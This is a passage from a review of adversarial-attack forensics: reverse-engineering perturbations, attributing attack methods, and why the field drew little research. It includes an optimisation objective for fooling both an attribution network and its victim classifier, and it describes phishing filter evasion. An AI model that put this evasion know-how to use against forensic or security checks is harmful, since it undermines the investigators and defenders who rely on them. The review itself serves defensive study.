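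Seeing more attacks does not help in the two-pixel case, because the best change to a linear model's input is the same for every input. A thousand attacks by Ann contain no more information than one. A polynomial model's slopes vary from input to input, so each new attack can rule out more candidates.

The method searches for values of K, C and O whose best attacks are closest to the observed ones. It needs the original inputs as well as the attacked ones, so it starts from the exact perturbations, which image researchers can so far only approximate. The defender must also know the general form of the attacker's problem (for example, that it includes an elliptical limit), but not the numbers in it.

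The researchers scored both reconstruction, which is whether the inferred attacker would produce the same attacks, and recovery, which is whether the inferred components are close to the true ones. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the defender's starting assumption. The results below are for artificial data, and extra information about the shape of the attacker's limit helped the linear capability scores.

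| Model | Inputs | Reconstruction | Capability recovered | Objective recovered | Knowledge recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | at least 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Linear | 16 | at least 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Polynomial | 2 | at least 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 |
| Polynomial | 16 | at least 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 |

With 16 inputs, the method could imitate an attacker of a linear model almost perfectly while revealing very little about the attacker's capability. On a real breast-cancer dataset with 30 inputs, reconstruction was perfect but the capability score was −11.7, so the inferred capability was much further from the truth than the starting assumption. Polynomial models did much better on artificial data, but knowledge remained hard to recover. In a test with 12 inputs, increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the knowledge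 score only from 0.46–0.48 to 0.49–0.50.

A defender may not need to know the attacker's true components. The researchers trained models to resist the inferred attacker and measured the improvement as a percentage of what they would have gained by knowing the real one. With inferred knowledge, the figure was 89 to 100 per cent, even on a dataset where the recovery score was close to zero. With inferred objectives, it was 72 to 105 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for a control that was given the same background information but no attacks.

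The practical benefit is smaller than the percentages suggest. In the classification tests, even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the average probability of the correct class by only 0.02 to 0.065. For capability, there was usually too little room for improvement to measure any gain.

The experiments used only linear, logistic and polynomial models with at most a few dozen inputs, and the theorem does not cover deep image classifiers. Similar ambiguities exist for deep classifiers, however. If PGD starts from the original image and takes a single step of size ε, it is identical to FGSM, so no analysis of the result could reveal which of the two the attacker ran.

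### Unfamiliar attacks and false trails

The attribution classifiers of Goebel, Dotter and Nicholson and their colleagues can choose only among the classes they were trained on, so they assign any new attack to one of those classes. Dotter and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system needs an "unknown" class, and Nicholson and Emanuele suggest training methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but neither group tested a solution. Checking for low scores across all known classes is not a reliable way to detect a new attack, because neural networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike their training data.

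An attacker can also mislead investigators, most easily by using someone else's tools. Several of these studies generated their attacks with public software libraries, so even correctly identifying the method may leave thousands of possible suspects. Dotter and colleagues therefore treat the attack method as one clue among several, alongside the attacker's infrastructure, habits and apparent intent.

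A more skilful attacker could target the attribution system directly. It is itself a neural network, and the attacker can search for one perturbation that deceives both it and the victim. If f is the victim and A the attribution network, the attacker looks for a δ within the budget that solves

minimise  loss(A, x + δ, s) − λ · loss(f, x + δ, y),

where s is the attack to be imitated, y is the correct class and λ balances the two aims. The first term makes the picture look like the work of another method, and the second makes the victim misclassify it. Carlini and Wagner had evaded detectors in much the same way.

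Dotter and colleagues warned in 2021 that an attacker with access to the attribution model might thwart it, and that perturbations computed on several networks together would probably defeat attempts to identify the victim network. Nicholson and Emanuele likewise did not test adaptive attacks. Their 85 per cent figure therefore applies to attackers who don't try to hide their method, although the attackers an investigator most wants to identify have the strongest reason to do so.

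## Why reverse-engineering drew so little research

Researchers who reverse-engineer attacks often remark that few others do. In 2022 Gong and colleagues knew of only a few earlier studies. A year later Nicholson and Emanuele wrote that "little work has been done" on estimating perturbations, and Yao and colleagues found that researchers had made little effort to learn what adversarial examples reveal. In 2026, six years after DARPA asked for proposals, *SHERLOC* still described the area as emerging.

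A count of papers is a better test of whether a problem is neglected than remarks by the people promoting it, who have a reason to stress its neglect. Nicholson and Emanuele, for example, presented their work as the first to show that a classifier can identify the attack method. They did not cite Goebel and colleagues or Dotter and colleagues, who had both built such classifiers two years earlier.

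### A rough count

Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, linked from a reading guide (Carlini, 2018), had passed 1,000 entries by November 2019. It had 13,697 when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Yao and colleagues cite nine earlier works on reverse-engineering deceptions, about one for every 1,500 entries on the list.

The two lists differ in date and scope. Carlini calls the long list unfiltered, so some of its papers may barely touch on the subject. The short list leaves out AdvMind, which infers an attacker's target class, and the schemes for tracing an attack to one copy of a model. But even if a hundred papers belonged on the short list, that would be less than 1 per cent of the number on the long list.

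The result depends more on how the field is defined. Yao and colleagues also classify one of their nine works, a 2022 paper on the traces of PGD-like attacks, as detection, and they describe perturbation estimation as related to purification. The field would be large if it included every detector and purifier. However, most of these methods are designed to flag an attacked image or restore its label, and they can do either without estimating δ accurately. Researchers therefore neglected two narrower tasks, recovering the perturbation itself and identifying its source.

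Researchers have documented several conditions that would discourage this work. The effect of each one is mostly inferred, because nobody appears to have surveyed researchers about why they chose other problems.

### Few attacks to investigate

The best-documented factor is a shortage of real cases. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers usually rely on simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures and harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

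Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that have been known for decades. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the tricks used in one such case. They include 25 changes to the style of a company's name, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones, which an investigator can see without a denoiser.

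More recent evidence supports this. OECD's incident-monitor entry *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (July 2026) described emails whose senders had inserted hidden, harmless text to get past both traditional and AI filters. The senders used language models to produce the emails in bulk, but the trick is close to one that Dalvi and colleagues simulated in 2004 by adding innocent words to spam. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade one.

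This evidence has gaps. The detector was uncertain about all 9,000 samples, so they would not have included a perturbation that made it confidently wrong. The incident database can only include attacks that somebody noticed, and invisible perturbations are meant to go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot prove" the claim in their title "(yet)".

An attacker can also search for a perturbation without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best, much as Square Attack does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point in reply to the claim that real attackers do not compute gradients. The lack of gradients in real incidents is therefore weaker evidence than a lack of optimised perturbations would be.

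Perturbations that protect artwork are an exception to the lack of research. Glaze and Nightshade are widely used, and researchers responded with LightShed and other removal methods. Recovery research may therefore appear when perturbations are common and anyone can obtain the program that makes them, though one case cannot establish the cause.

### What norm-limited attacks leave out

In 2018 a group that included Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM, questioned whether small perturbations were the right thing to study for security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences considered "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. They distinguish attackers by what they are free to submit:

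| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | The usual assumption in papers on small perturbations |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that looks or sounds genuine | An advertisement that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
| Any input that carries certain content | Malware that still works |
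| Anything at all | The same voice command, if the attacker doesn't care who hears it |

People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic copyright checks. Their viewers notice and don't mind, so the streamers have no reason to keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues say that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of an attacker bound by them. They exempt from their criticism some older research on spam and malware, and work on small perturbations with aims other than security.

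The criticism applies especially to perturbation recovery. The methods of Gong and colleagues and of Thaker and colleagues assume that x' = x + δ, where δ is small or has a known structure. Filming a screen changes almost every pixel by a large amount, and an attacker who makes a picture from scratch leaves no original to recover. Training a classifier to resist small changes may still help it resist other changes to some extent, but an estimate of δ is of little use if the attacker never added one.

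Carlini and colleagues defend small perturbations as a necessary test of a classifier, but their argument is not a reason to expect an investigator to encounter such perturbations. In slides from a later talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack and defend real systems, and noted that limits on the norm of a perturbation don't matter for malware.

Real systems also contain more than one model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger pipelines. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other techniques in a series of layers. The first layers block mass attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layer,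 which few events reach. An attacker has to get past every layer and does not receive an immediate answer. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

The money and time an attack takes also matter. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its members' expertise. A criminal with such expertise has little reason to learn a more laborious method.

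Demand from organisations was also weak. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cites a survey in which almost 90 per cent of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. It is fairly safe to infer that few of them wanted specialists to analyse attacks on those models.

### Easier problems with clearer rewards

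Researchers may have favoured detecting attacks over recovering the perturbations because detection is easier. Gong and colleagues call it a relatively simpler problem, since a rough measure of the distance between attacked and ordinary pictures can be enough. A service that detects an attack can also reject the picture without knowing what the attacker added. The difference in difficulty is documented, but nobody has shown that it drew researchers away from recovery.

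The lack of a shared benchmark probably also discouraged research. Researchers can submit a new defence to RobustBench and compare its robust accuracy with that of dozens of others, but recovery has no equivalent ranking. Research groups have instead created their own adversarial images and chosen their own attack classes and measures of success. To show that a new method is better, a researcher would have to rebuild the earlier experiments. The lack of a benchmark may also be a result of the neglect, since few people build a ranking for a handful of methods.

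The lack of worst-case guarantees may have put off other researchers. Adaptive attacks had broken many defences, so researchers had good reason to distrust any result that depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. CDD-RED, for example, restored far fewer labels once the attacker knew about the denoiser. Researchers who wanted proofs could work on certified defences, which already had them. This explanation fits the history of the field, but it is an inference.

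Funding for this research was concentrated at DARPA. Gong and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both thank its RED programme for support, and Nicholson and Emanuele name an agreement with the agency. The first two papers also have five authors in common, so there are fewer independent groups than the number of papers suggests. A field that relies on one programme is likely to slow down when the money runs out. It is unclear from the acknowledgements, however, whether other funders rejected such projects or never received a proposal. DARPA's support may also be the reason most of this research exists, in which case it does not explain why there were so few papers.

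### The move to language models

Many researchers have since moved from image classifiers to large language models and other generative models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) document this shift in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* and argue that the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones.

The shift away from image classifiers can explain only part of the lack of research. DARPA announced its programme in 2020, when image classifiers were still the usual subject, and few people worked on reverse-engineering even then. The shift more plausibly explains why the papers of 2021 to 2023 had so few successors.

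Reverse-engineering is also harder to define for attacks on language models. An attack on an image classifier usually starts from a picture with a correct label. Someone who writes a deceptive request to a language model from scratch has altered nothing, so an investigator has no original text to restore. The attacker's method and identity would still be worth knowing, but subtracting an estimated original would not reveal them.

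### Whether forensics deserves more work

One argument for more research is that a defender who acts after the attacker has an advantage, which Gilmer and colleagues call significant. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. Most research on defences assumes instead that the defender acts first and must withstand every possible attack. That standard may therefore be too strict for a forensic tool, at least until attackers learn how the tool works and adapt.

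Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By the same reasoning, a tool that identifies unmodified public attack software could be useful even if an expert could evade it. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest that the risk of being identified might deter some attackers.

Recovered perturbations could also help investigators infer some properties of an unfamiliar attack. Gong and colleagues measured how similarly 15 combinations of attack method and victim network affected a classifier's logits. CDD-RED's estimates largely preserved the pattern of similarities among the true attacks, so an investigator could look for the closest match to a new attack in a library of known ones. According to Route Fifty, DARPA expected such information to suggest which defences would work best. The defences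 that *SHERLOC* built around inferred attackers support that expectation, though only for simple models.

The case against forensic research starts from the same evidence about real attackers. Unskilled attackers, whom these tools could catch, mostly use tricks that a person can see. Skilled attackers, who might use optimised perturbations, are also the most able to hide their method. The research is therefore useful mainly against attackers in between, who run published attack software without disguising it, and nobody has shown that there are many of them.

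Training data is a further obstacle, because an investigator may have only a few suspicious pictures from an unknown source. DARPA complained that existing methods failed without direct access to the network or large training datasets. Yet Gong and colleagues needed tens of thousands of attacked pictures with their originals, and Yao and colleagues trained the victim networks themselves.

Better defences may also make forensics harder, because they could reduce both the number of successful attacks and the evidence that each one contains. Yao and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks revealed less about the victim network than attacks on ordinary ones. They attribute this to the weaker gradients of robust networks, which leave less of a trace in the perturbation.

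The low priority seems reasonable for small perturbations to ordinary photographs, since a better defence helps against attackers whom nobody can identify, while attribution helps only after an attack is discovered. But this argument depends heavily on the claim that such attacks are rare, and the searches so far could easily have missed them. A company could test that claim by searching for traces of public attack software in images that its classifier confidently misclassified. This check would miss attackers who disguise their work, but even a few dozen confirmed cases would weaken the main reason for neglecting the problem and give researchers their first real attacks to study.
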